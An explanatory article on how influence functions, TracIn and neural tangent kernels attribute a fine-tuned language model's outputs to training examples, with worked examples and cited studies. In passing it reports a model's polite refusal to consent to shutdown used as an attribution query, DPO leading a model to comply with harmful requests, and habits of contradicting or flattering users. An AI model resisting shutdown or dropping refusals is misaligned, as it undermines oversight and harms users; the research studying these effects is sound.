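# How Training Examples Influence a Fine-Tuned Model's Outputs: Influence Functions and Neural Tangent Kernels

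## What it means for a training example to influence a fine-tuned model

Training data attribution methods quantify each training example's contribution to a machine learning model's behaviour. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants, are usually pretrained on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, often a few thousand to a few million examples, and shapes how the model answers. Influence functions and neural tangent kernels are mathematical tools for estimating how much each fine-tuning example contributed to a particular answer.

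Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Chunky Post-Training* that when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replies that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13. Some feature of the question sets off a habit of contradicting the user. Poor arithmetic does not explain the reply, because the model gives the right sum. Murray and colleagues think such habits come from the way developers assemble fine-tuning data, in chunks that each teach one behaviour but also carry accidental correlations. They traced behaviours to training data in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers have released all of its training data, and not in Claude. To repair the habit, a developer needs to know which examples taught it.

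A text search is sometimes enough to find the training examples behind a model's behavior. When OpenAI's models began to use goblins and gremlins often in metaphors, the company traced the habit to a reward signal from training a "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data then found many examples containing the two words. The arithmetic reply is harder to trace, because the examples behind it need not mention 5, 8 or 13. They could be corrections of false claims about history. Influence methods therefore use each example's effect on the model's parameters instead of its wording.

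### Parameters, losses and kinds of fine-tuning

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, about seven billion in the smaller open models that researchers often use. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Researchers work with the logarithm of this product, called the log-probability of the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and its log-probability is about −1.02. A more probable answer has a log-probability closer to zero.

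Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with answers that the model should learn to give. The loss on an example measures how badly the model does on it, and in SFT it is simply the log-probability of the desired answer with the sign reversed. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss climbs fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way:

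$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, z the training example, L the loss, ∇ the gradient, and η the learning rate, a small number that sets the step length. Real training runs average the gradients of a small batch of examples at each step, and most use an optimizer that rescales the result.

Many developers save memory by fine-tuning with low-rank adapters (LoRA), freezing the original parameters and training only small matrices added alongside them. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned models this way on 5,900 examples of bad advice on topics such as careers, and asked which examples did most to make the models harmful on unrelated subjects. They computed gradients only for the adapter's parameters, because training changes no others.

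Other fine-tuning data come as preference pairs, each a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. Developers can train a reward model on the pairs to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and uses the pairs to raise the log-probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Preference pairs can also cause unwanted behavior. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how DPO led the open model OLMo 2 7B to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused.

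### From a behaviour to a query

An influence method needs a query, which is a single number that depends smoothly on the model's parameters. A description such as "the model contradicts people for no reason" can't be differentiated, so it has to be replaced by such a number. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) uses the log-probability of a completion given a prompt. In its best-known query, the prompt asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the completion is a polite refusal. Only the tokens of the refusal count towards the number. For the arithmetic case, the query could be the log-probability of "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect" after the user's question.

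Measuring the habit by a single log-probability loses a lot of information. The log-probability is for one wording of one answer to one prompt, while the habit can appear in countless wordings. Examples that taught the model to write short English sentences will raise the log-probability too, along with those that taught the contradiction. It can also change without any visible change in behaviour. An answer whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand gains as much log-probability as one that rises from 5% to 50%, but users would notice only the second change.

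Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, measured how much the choice of number matters. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice science questions with written explanations, after planting wrong answers in some examples and mismatched explanations in others. They then ranked the training examples by influence and measured how well each ranking placed the planted examples first, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to the share of planted examples for a random one. For the wrong answers, queries built on the answer token scored 0.64 to 0.94, while a query built on the loss over the explanation scored only 0.11 to 0.13. For the mismatched explanations, gradient similarity (the dot product or cosine of two examples' loss gradients) scored higher with the explanation loss (0.596) than with a query on the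 answer (0.242). The default, an average over the whole response, seems to dilute the signal from the few tokens that carry a wrong answer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) likewise reports that the right loss focuses attribution on the relevant tokens.

To build their query, Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers from the fine-tuned model to each of 44 prompts and had another language model score every answer for harmfulness. They weighted each answer by the difference between its score and the average for that prompt. Harmful and harmless answers therefore get weights of opposite sign, so whatever they share, such as being in English, largely cancels. This brings the query closer to the behaviour, but any mistakes in the scoring also affect it.

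### Three questions under one name

With a query in hand, "how much did this example matter?" still has at least three readings.

An example's leave-one-out effect is the change in the query's number when the developer deletes the example and repeats the fine-tuning from the pretrained model. This is the measure closest to the everyday sense of responsibility, but it is misleading when the data contain near copies. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) points out that deleting one copy is likely to change nothing, even when the copies together are influential. The leave-one-out effect also covers only what fine-tuning changed, because retraining starts from the pretrained model. If the model had already learned a habit in pretraining, every fine-tuning example might have an effect near zero. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM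 Data Attribution* avoids this problem by fine-tuning models on invented facts, which they could only have learned from the fine-tuning documents.

Each training example normally has a weight of one in the total loss. If one example's weight rises to 1.001 and the model is trained until it settles again, the number measured on the query shifts slightly. Influence functions use gradients and the curvature of the loss to estimate the rate of this change per unit of weight. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses this rate to estimate the effect of removing an example, which lowers its weight from one to zero. The estimate treats the change as linear, so it predicts that adding a copy of the example would have an equal and opposite effect.

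One way to define an example's influence, without retraining, is to apply one more update to the finished model using that example and measure how the query's value changes. Gradient similarity estimates this change. This definition suits someone who has downloaded a finished model and knows little about how its makers trained it. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose a fuller version for that situation. They propose training the finished model further on the whole dataset, doing the same without the example, and averaging the difference over several random orderings. They call the result the model's sensitivity to the example, and reserve "contribution" for the effect measured by retraining from the start.

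In a model small enough to work out by hand, each question has a different numerical answer. The model has one parameter, which is also its prediction, and three training examples, the numbers 1, 2 and 9. The loss on each example is half the squared distance from the prediction, so training settles on the mean, 4. The query is the prediction itself.

| Change made to the example 9 | Effect on the prediction |
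|---|---|
| Remove it and retrain | falls from 4 to 1.5, a change of −2.5 |
| Raise its weight slightly and retrain | rises at a rate of 1.67 per unit of weight |
| Take one more step on it, with learning rate 0.1 | rises from 4 to 4.5, a change of +0.5 |

Using the slope to estimate the effect of removal gives a fall of 1.67, which is a third less than the actual fall. All three results still show that the example 9 raises the prediction.

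In larger models, even the ranking of examples can depend on how influence is defined. Li and colleagues showed this with a simple classifier of clothing images. They ranked examples by the effect of slightly reweighting each one and letting the model converge again, and this ranking was almost uncorrelated with the ranking from a single training step. Removing an example and substantially increasing its weight also produced different rankings. Poor approximation cannot explain these differences, because the classifier was simple enough to compute each effect accurately. So when two attribution methods disagree about a real language model, one may be inaccurate, or both may be accurate but measure different effects.

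### Sign and scale

Here, an influence score estimates the change in the query's number per unit of extra weight on a training example. A positive score means more weight raises the number. If the query is the log-probability of an unwanted answer, the examples with the largest positive scores are the ones suspected of making that answer more likely. The total loss is the sum of the losses on the individual examples, so removing an example takes away one unit of weight. The forecast change from removal is therefore the score with its sign reversed. Example 9 above has a score of +1.67 and a forecast of −1.67.

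Published papers follow other conventions. Koh and Liang, like Grosse and colleagues, average the losses, which multiplies every raw score by the number of examples (the 9 would get a score of 5), so they divide by that number again when they predict the effect of removing an example. Koh and Liang also score the effect on the loss of a test example, so an example that supports the model's answer gets a negative score. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* counts a reduction in loss as positive, and introduces the terms "proponent" for a training example that reduces the loss and "opponent" for one that increases it. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence. Wei and colleagues score the effect of leaving an example out,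 which reverses the sign again. A change of scale doesn't affect the ranking, but overlooking a change of sign reverses it, so the most helpful examples appear to be the most harmful.

### The cost of retraining

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every training example takes one training run per example. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee looked for the sources of behaviors such as telling users that their feelings are valid. To save compute, they trained adapters for OLMo 3 7B on a 1% sample of its fine-tuning data. Even that sample held about 25,000 examples, so measuring every leave-one-out effect would take about 25,000 runs.

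One run per example would not be enough to measure its influence either, because the outcome also depends on the adapter's random starting values and the order of the data. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each filtered dataset they tested, even though they removed large fractions of the data at a time. The effect of a single example is far smaller and would presumably take more runs to detect. Even 12 runs for each of their 5,900 examples would add up to 70,800 runs, which would take about eight years on one machine at an hour per run.

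Estimates avoid this because the gradient of a training example does not depend on the query, so a developer can compute it once and compare it with as many queries as memory allows. Rosser and Lee needed about two hours on eight high-end graphics processors to score their 25,000 examples with EK-FAC, an approximation of the loss's curvature that makes influence functions practical for large models. Fine-tuning data are easier to score than pretraining data. Grosse and colleagues, who worked with pretraining data, calculated that computing gradients for an entire corpus would take as much computation as the pretraining itself, so they had to search a fraction of it. Researchers now use retraining mainly to check the estimates on a few chosen subsets of the data.

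### From robust statistics to fine-tuning

In the 1970s statisticians wanted to know whether single data points had an outsized effect on their conclusions. Frank Hampel described the "influence curve" of an estimate in 1974, and Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg developed related tools for regression in the early 1980s. Koh and Liang brought influence functions to neural networks in 2017. A year later Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel, a table of dot products between the gradients of a network's outputs on different inputs, and proved that the table stays fixed during training in the limit of infinitely wide networks. In 2020 Garima and colleagues published TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products over checkpoints saved during training. By then other researchers were applying influence functions to language tasks. Before 2023 the largest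 model analysed with influence functions had 300 million parameters; Grosse and colleagues analysed models with up to 52 billion. They studied only pretrained models, but in a talk on the work, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse said they ultimately wanted to understand fine-tuning, because a serious failure would probably come from one of its unintended consequences. The first systematic study of influence functions in fine-tuning, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), found that they performed poorly in most of the settings tested. The most basic reason it gave was that a model's parameters can change without a corresponding change in its behaviour.

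## How one training step on an example changes another output

Fine-tuning consists of many small steps. Estimating how one step changes the model's output on a query requires only two gradients, and most other influence methods build on this estimate.

### The first-order estimate

Write q(θ) for the query, and take one gradient step on a training example z. The parameters move by −η∇L(z, θ). Over such a short distance the query changes almost in a straight line, so its change is roughly its own gradient multiplied by the move:

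$$q(\theta_{\text{new}}) - q(\theta) \approx \nabla q(\theta)\cdot(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta) = -\eta\,\nabla q(\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. A parameter contributes only if the step changes it and the query's output depends on it. In the one-parameter model of the numbers 1, 2 and 9, the query's output has gradient 1 and the loss on the example 9 has gradient 4 − 9 = −5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula gives the same change as before, +0.5.

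If the query is the log-probability of an answer, its gradient is the negative of the SFT loss gradient on that answer. This minus sign cancels the one in the gradient descent update, so the change equals the learning rate times the gradient similarity of the training example and the answer. The step makes the answer more probable if this dot product is positive. The relation is symmetric. If a step on a history question raises the log-probability of a geography answer, a step on the geography question would raise the history answer's log-probability by the same amount, to first order.

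The estimate ignores the curvature of the query, so its error grows with the square of the step length. Garima and colleagues tested the estimate on a 240,000-parameter network that classifies handwritten digits. They compared the estimated and actual change in loss on 100 test images at each training step and found a correlation of 0.978.

The first-order estimate can also be used to divide a batch's effect among its examples. The estimated change is a sum, so in a batch of b examples, each one contributes its own dot product times η/b. There is no obvious way to divide the exact change, because the examples all act on the model at once.

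### Three factors in one step

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one example on another into three factors. These are easier to interpret than a dot product, which doesn't show why one example affects the other. They start with a model that chooses one label from a fixed set. They train it for one step on an updated input, x_u, whose correct label is y_u, and examine how the log-probabilities of all the labels change on an observed input, x_o.

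Before it produces probabilities, the model computes a raw score for each label, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total. The parameters affect the probabilities only through the logits, so the chain rule gives:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) = -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u) + O(\eta^2)$$

Here π stands for the model's probabilities. With V labels, A and K are V × V matrices and G is a vector of length V.

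G is the residual, the gap between the model's prediction on the training input and the correct label. For the usual cross-entropy loss, it equals the predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct label's entry. If the model already gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the residual is close to zero and the step has little effect on the model's output for any input.

K is the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK). Each entry is the dot product of two gradients, one for a logit on the observed input and one for a logit on the updated input. An entry is large when the two logits depend on the same parameters in similar ways. K determines how the push on the updated input's logits changes the observed input's logits.

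The term A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, and depends only on the current prediction on the observed input. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from the change in each logit. Raising all the logits by the same amount does not change the probabilities, so only differences from this average matter. Ren (2025) calls A a centering operator in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that develops the same framework.

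For example, when a network is learning to classify handwritten digits, a step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of the label "4" on other images of 4s. It also raises the probability of "4" on images of 9s, which look similar, but hardly changes the predictions on images of 0s. Over many steps these effects accumulate, and the network gives images of 4s a noticeably higher probability of being 9s. According to Ren, this confusion fades as training approaches convergence.

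### An example with three labels

Suppose a model assigns three labels probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 on the observed input, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on the updated input. The correct label for the updated input is label 1. The learning rate is 1, and the eNTK is 0.5 times the identity matrix, so each logit on the updated input affects only the same label's logit on the observed input, at half strength.

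The residual is (0.5 − 1, 0.4, 0.1) = (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Multiplying it by −1 × 0.5 gives the changes in the observed input's logits, (0.25, −0.2, −0.05). Their average, weighted by the observed input's probabilities, is 0.2 × 0.25 − 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.05 = −0.095. Subtracting this average from each logit change gives the estimated changes in log-probability.

| Observed input | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
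|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Change in logit | +0.25 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Estimated change in log-probability | +0.345 | −0.105 | +0.045 |
| Exact change in log-probability | +0.328 | −0.122 | +0.028 |
| Exact probability after the step | 0.278 | 0.620 | 0.103 |

Label 3 becomes more probable even though the step lowers its logit, because label 2 holds most of the probability and its logit falls further. On an input with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the same logit changes would give estimates of +0.0375, −0.4125 and −0.2625, so label 1 would barely gain and label 3 would fall. A training example can therefore raise or lower an answer's probability, depending on what the model already predicts for that prompt.

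The estimate for label 1 is too high by 0.017. With a learning rate of 0.1, the change would be about ten times smaller and the error about a hundred times smaller. The "exact" figures assume that the logits change linearly during the step, but in a real network they don't, which adds to the error.

### From labels to sequences of tokens

A language model chooses each token of its answer from the whole vocabulary. In SFT the earlier tokens that it sees come from the answer in the dataset, not from its own output, and a mask hides the later ones. This makes it possible to treat the prompt and answer together as one input, χ, and each position in the answer as a separate classification. A step on an answer with L tokens changes the prediction at position m of another answer by:

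$$[\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid \chi_o)]_m = -\eta \sum_{l=1}^{L} A_m(\chi_o)\, K_{m,l}(\chi_o, \chi_u)\, G_l(\chi_u) + O(\eta^2)$$

This version, from Ren's thesis, has a separate kernel for each pair of positions, so every token in the training answer can affect every token in the observed one. The change in the observed answer's log-probability is found by taking the entry for the token that occurs at each of its positions and adding these entries. To first order, this sum equals the learning rate times the dot product of the two loss gradients.

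The dot product takes far less computation than the kernel. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the kernel for a single pair of positions has 2.5 billion entries, and two answers of 100 tokens each have 10,000 such pairs. For language models, Ren and Sutherland therefore tracked only a lower bound on the kernel's size, which they calculated by dividing the observed change in log-probabilities by the sizes of A and G.

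The kernel now depends on the answers as well as the prompts, so we can ask how learning one answer to a prompt changes the probability of a different answer to the same prompt.

### What happens to answers outside the training set

Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on two small Qwen1.5 models. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples from a preference dataset, either Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback, using only the prompts and the chosen answers. They took 500 of the training prompts as probes and paired each one with other texts, such as the rejected answer, paraphrases and unrelated sentences. After every 25 updates, they measured the average log-probability of each kind of text as an answer to the probe prompts.

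| Text paired with the training prompt | Its log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| Chosen answer | Rises throughout |
| Rejected answer, or ChatGPT's rephrasing of the chosen one | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Chosen answer to a question from the test set | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Random English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Chosen answer to another training question | Rises throughout, but more slowly |
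| Words of the chosen answer in random order | Falls throughout |

The broad trends were the same across the models. Ren and Sutherland explain them by two opposing effects. Learning the chosen answer raises the probability of similar texts through the kernel, and even a random English sentence is somewhat similar. But probabilities must sum to one, so raising the probability of the chosen answer also lowers that of other texts. The residual shrinks as the model learns the chosen answer, which weakens the upward effect until the downward effect is larger. Shuffled words are too dissimilar to receive much of the upward effect, so their probability falls from the start.

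This explains the differences between texts well, but the turning point less well. Both pressures depend on the residual, so if it only shrank, both would weaken together and the curve would flatten without reversing. Something else must change the balance between them, perhaps a shift in which tokens the model still gets wrong. The explanation also assumes that the kernel's ranking of texts by similarity stays fairly stable during training.

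Better evidence for the role of similarity comes from changing the training answers. When the models trained on chosen answers, rephrasings of those answers lost probability more slowly than the models' own original answers, while rephrasings of the rejected answers lost it at about the same rate. When Ren and Sutherland trained a model on the rejected answers instead, the pattern reversed. The texts were the same in both cases, so their style or length can't explain the difference.

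Examples don't have to be similar in meaning to influence one another. Training on one text written by ChatGPT strongly affected the model's output for others, whatever they were about, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the model may be picking up idioms that ChatGPT often uses. A developer looking for the source of a behaviour may therefore find influential examples that share its style but not its subject.

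Most surprisingly, the answers to other training questions keep becoming more probable as responses to the probe prompt, even though no training example pairs them with it. Their probability rises because they are similar to the chosen answer and because the model is trained directly on them as answers to their own questions. Ren and Sutherland propose that this explains one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts that belong to another.

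In the thesis, Ren limits the idea to cases where a model takes a fact out of context, and calls the explanation hypothetical. In one example, a model asked for code to calculate an F1 score (a measure of a classifier's accuracy) imports a function called "fscore" from the scikit-learn library. The function doesn't exist, but the name may have appeared in online discussions in the training data.

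The experiments support only part of this explanation. They measured the log-probabilities of whole answers, not how often the models hallucinated. The "fscore" example also concerns text from pretraining, while the experiments tracked answers from fine-tuning.

### Adding up the steps with TracIn

A training run may use the same example in several steps. TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, adds up the example's effects over the run. In its ideal form, with one example per step, an example's influence on a test output is the total fall in the test loss over the steps that used it. The influences of all the training examples add up to the whole fall in the test loss between the start and end of training.

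The ideal form is impractical, because the developer would have to choose the test output before training or replay the whole run. The practical version, TracInCP, uses checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that many developers save during training anyway:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z, \theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z', \theta_i)$$

Here z is the training example, z′ is the test output, and θ₁ to θₖ are the saved checkpoints. Each term is the one-step estimate at one checkpoint. The formula assumes that training uses each example once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. It can also score examples that the model never trained on, since each term estimates what a step on the example would have done at that checkpoint.

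To test the method, Garima and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. More than 80% of the mislabelled images were in the first fifth of the ranking, compared with less than 50% when the ranking used either influence functions or another earlier method.

Detecting mislabelled examples doesn't test whether a method can predict effects on other outputs. The dot product of a gradient with itself is its squared length, so a method can do well by finding examples with large gradients. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) found that gradient-based attribution was no better at detecting mislabelled examples than the length of the gradient alone, or than the similarity of the model's internal representations.

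### What TracIn misses

TracIn measures an example's effect at the step where the model trains on it, and does not account for how later steps change that effect. Suppose the model whose one parameter is its prediction starts at 0 and trains once on each number with a learning rate of 0.5, so that each step moves the prediction halfway to the example. In the order 9, 2, 1, the prediction goes from 0 to 4.5, then to 3.25 and 2.125. The sum over steps attributes a rise of 4.5 to the 9. Without the 9, however, the prediction would have ended at 1, so the 9 raised the final prediction by only 1.125, because the two later steps each halved its effect. In the order 1, 2, 9, the 9 raises the prediction from 1.25 to 5.125, and the full rise remains because no steps follow.

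Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) show in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that an early training example loses influence on a language model when similar examples follow it. If a model reads one text about quantum computing and then many more, it could have learned much the same things from the later texts. The paper estimates that, in a training run of Pythia-410M, examples seen very early or late had the most influence on the final model.

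TracInCP ignores when an example appears in training. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that TracInCP gives two identical examples the same score, while the step-by-step version would almost certainly give them different ones. Garima and colleagues see this as an improvement, because another run would shuffle the data differently. Ignoring order is reasonable for a developer who wants to know what models tend to learn from a dataset, but it is less helpful for explaining one particular model, especially if its developers trained it on different kinds of data in a fixed order.

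The optimizer is another source of error. TracIn assumes plain gradient descent, but developers almost always train modern language models with AdamW, which uses momentum, a running average of recent gradients. With the common setting of 0.9, a new gradient gets only a tenth of the weight in this average and continues to affect the parameters for many steps.

AdamW also adapts the step size for each parameter, dividing it by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. This can reverse the sign of an example's effect. Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient of the training loss is (10, 0.1), and the gradient of the loss on the query's answer is (0.1, −5). Their dot product is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a small step of plain gradient descent would make the answer more probable. On its first step, AdamW would move both parameters by about the same amount, as if the training gradient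 were (1, 1). The dot product would then be −4.9, so the answer would become less probable.

Garima and colleagues noted that other optimizers would require a new derivation, though they expected the checkpoint formula to keep its form. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how assuming the wrong optimizer affects the accuracy of influence estimates. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B with AdamW, then retrained it, each time leaving one example out of one step. They compared the actual effects with two estimates that follow an example's effect through the later steps. The estimate that assumed plain gradient descent had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the actual effects, and the one that modelled AdamW had a correlation of 0.67. At a learning rate twelve times higher, the correlations fell to 0.16 and 0.28, so correcting the optimizer does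 not remove the error of the first-order approximation. TracIn also assumes plain gradient descent, and it doesn't follow an example's effect through the later steps.

Using only a few checkpoints causes further errors, because the gradients at a checkpoint can differ from those at the step that used the example. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the mislabelled images near the top of the ranking included more deer and frogs at an early checkpoint and more trucks at a later one, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. In the experiment with handwritten digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final checkpoint did. Garima and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because the gradients become tiny once the loss levels off.

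Many researchers nevertheless use only the last checkpoint, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes. TracIn then reduces to the similarity between two examples' gradients in the finished model. Unusual examples with very large gradients can dominate the resulting influence rankings. When Garima and colleagues used TracIn on a text classifier, they removed misclassified training examples from the results because these had large gradients and appeared as strong influences on many different test examples.

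Recording gradients during training avoids recomputing them at checkpoints. Nautival's tool records a compressed gradient for each example, which added 2.6% to the training time of a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. It is faster than LogIX, an existing tool that needs a second pass over the data, and on a small transformer its scores predicted the results of retraining about as well.

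## When a fixed kernel can stand in for a whole fine-tuning run

Adding up an example's effects step by step requires gradients from many points in the run, because the gradients change as the parameters move. If they hardly changed, the pretrained model's gradients would be enough to predict the result of the whole run, or of a run on any subset of the data, without retraining. How close real fine-tuning comes to this depends on the task, the prompt and the length of training.

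### Linearisation and the kernel regime

Write θ₀ for the pretrained parameters and f for one of the model's outputs, such as a logit. Near θ₀, the output is approximately:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The right-hand side is linear in the parameters, but it depends on the input x in as complicated a way as the original network does. Training this simplified model is a linear regression in which each input's features are its gradient at θ₀. The one-step estimate makes the same approximation over a single step, but here the approximation has to hold over the whole distance that fine-tuning moves the parameters.

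In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) define the kernel regime by two conditions. The output must change almost linearly with each parameter update, and the gradients must stay close to their pretrained values. The second condition keeps the eNTK fixed, since its entries are dot products of those gradients.

Researchers have proved that the linear approximation holds throughout training for infinitely wide networks with random starting parameters and a squared loss. The proof doesn't cover pretrained language models, which have finite width and start fine-tuning with parameters that are far from random. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) notes that the support for these models is only empirical. But a pretrained model can often do much of the task already, so fine-tuning may not need to change its parameters much.

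### Kernel regression

With a squared loss, the linearised model has an exact solution. Every gradient step adds multiples of the training examples' gradients to the parameters, so the total change is a weighted sum of those gradients. Substituting this sum into the linear formula turns each product of two gradients into an entry of the eNTK. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, give the result in this form:

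$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, K(x, x_i), \qquad \alpha = K^{+}\big(y - f_0(X)\big)$$

Here f₀ is the pretrained model's output, y is the list of targets, and f₀(X) is the pretrained model's outputs on the training inputs. K⁺ is the inverse of the training examples' eNTK matrix, or the pseudo-inverse if the matrix isn't invertible. The weights α make the model fit the training targets.

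The formula splits the change in the query's output into one contribution per training example, αᵢK(x, xᵢ). Suppose a model has three parameters, two training examples A and B have gradients (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and the query has gradient (1, 0, 0). Fine-tuning has to raise the output on A by 3 and leave the output on B unchanged. Each training example has a kernel entry of 2 with itself, and the entries between A, B and the query are all 1.

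| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Change needed in its own output | 3 | 0 |
| Weight α | 2 | −1 |
| Contribution to the query's output | +2 | −1 |
| Change in the query's output if we remove the example and refit | −1 | +0.5 |

The query's output rises by 1, the sum of the two contributions. B contributes −1 even though the pretrained model already fits it. Learning A would also raise B's output, and the correction that keeps B's output unchanged lowers the query's output.

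An example's contribution differs from its leave-one-out effect because the contribution describes one fitted model, while removing the example produces another model with different weights. Removing A lowers the query's output by 1, its whole rise, rather than by A's contribution of 2, because B no longer needs correcting. Finding the leave-one-out effect requires deleting the example's row and column from K and solving again, which takes little time when K is small.

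Researchers usually add a constant to the diagonal of K to stop the weights from becoming too large. A larger constant corresponds roughly to fewer training steps, according to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026). With the cross-entropy loss that language models use, the output is still a weighted sum of kernel entries, but the weights have no closed-form solution, so researchers have to find them by numerical optimisation.

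### The first test on language models

Malladi and colleagues tested the kernel on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model pretrained to fill in blanks in text. They used 14 classification tasks, including sentiment, news topics, paraphrase and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). For each task, they drew five random training sets with 16 examples per label and five with 64.

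The model was fine-tuned in two ways. The standard way attaches a new classifier to the model's internal representation of the text. The other adds a prompt to the text, such as "It was" and a blank after a film review, and compares the model's logits for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. The prompt makes the task resemble pretraining.

This table compares accuracy after prompt-based fine-tuning by plain gradient descent with the accuracy of kernel regression, using 64 examples per label.

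| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| AG News (news topic) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Malladi and colleagues report that the kernel consistently reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. Because two models can have the same accuracy but have learned differently, they also tested the two conditions of the kernel regime directly. They required the linearised model, when given the fine-tuned parameters, to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative difference between the eNTK before and after fine-tuning to be less than 2. Eight tasks consistently met all the criteria.

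These hand-picked thresholds are lenient. A linearised model can pass while achieving only half of fine-tuning's improvement, and a relative difference of 1 means the change is as large as the kernel entry itself. Even on SST-2, one of the clearest successes, the average relative difference was 0.66 with 64 examples per label. The eNTK can therefore change considerably while kernel regression still nearly matches fine-tuning's accuracy.

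On tasks where the kernel was only 3 points behind fine-tuning with a prompt, it fell up to 16 points behind without one. Malladi and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If the error on the prompted task vanishes as the pretrained model gets wider, fine-tuning needs only tiny parameter changes and stays in the kernel regime. Without a prompt, fine-tuning has to train a new classifier, which doesn't start with such a low error.

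The best evidence for this explanation comes from changing the prompt while keeping the task the same. Removing "It was" from the SST-2 prompt, leaving only the blank, lowered the kernel's accuracy with 16 examples per label from 88.3% to 78.3%, while fine-tuning's accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 88.1%. The assumption about width has less support. RoBERTa-large, which is both wider and deeper than RoBERTa-base, had a lower average error signal before fine-tuning on only four of the nine tasks tested.

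Five tasks consistently failed to show kernel behaviour: TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA (judging the polarity of short phrases). Malladi and colleagues attribute this to unnatural prompts. The TREC prompt adds only a colon, and the entailment prompts can insert "Maybe" ungrammatically between two sentences. Unnatural prompts don't explain everything, because the pretrained model did much better than chance on MNLI and SNLI, where the kernel did poorly, but close to chance on QNLI and RTE (another entailment task), where the kernel often did well.

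The kernel can also fall further behind fine-tuning as the amount of training data grows. On MNLI, it was 6.2 points behind with 16 examples per label, 8.3 points behind with 64, and 11.0 points behind with 512. On SST-2, the gap never exceeded 1 point. A kernel's success with a few dozen examples is therefore weak evidence that it can stand in for fine-tuning on many thousands.

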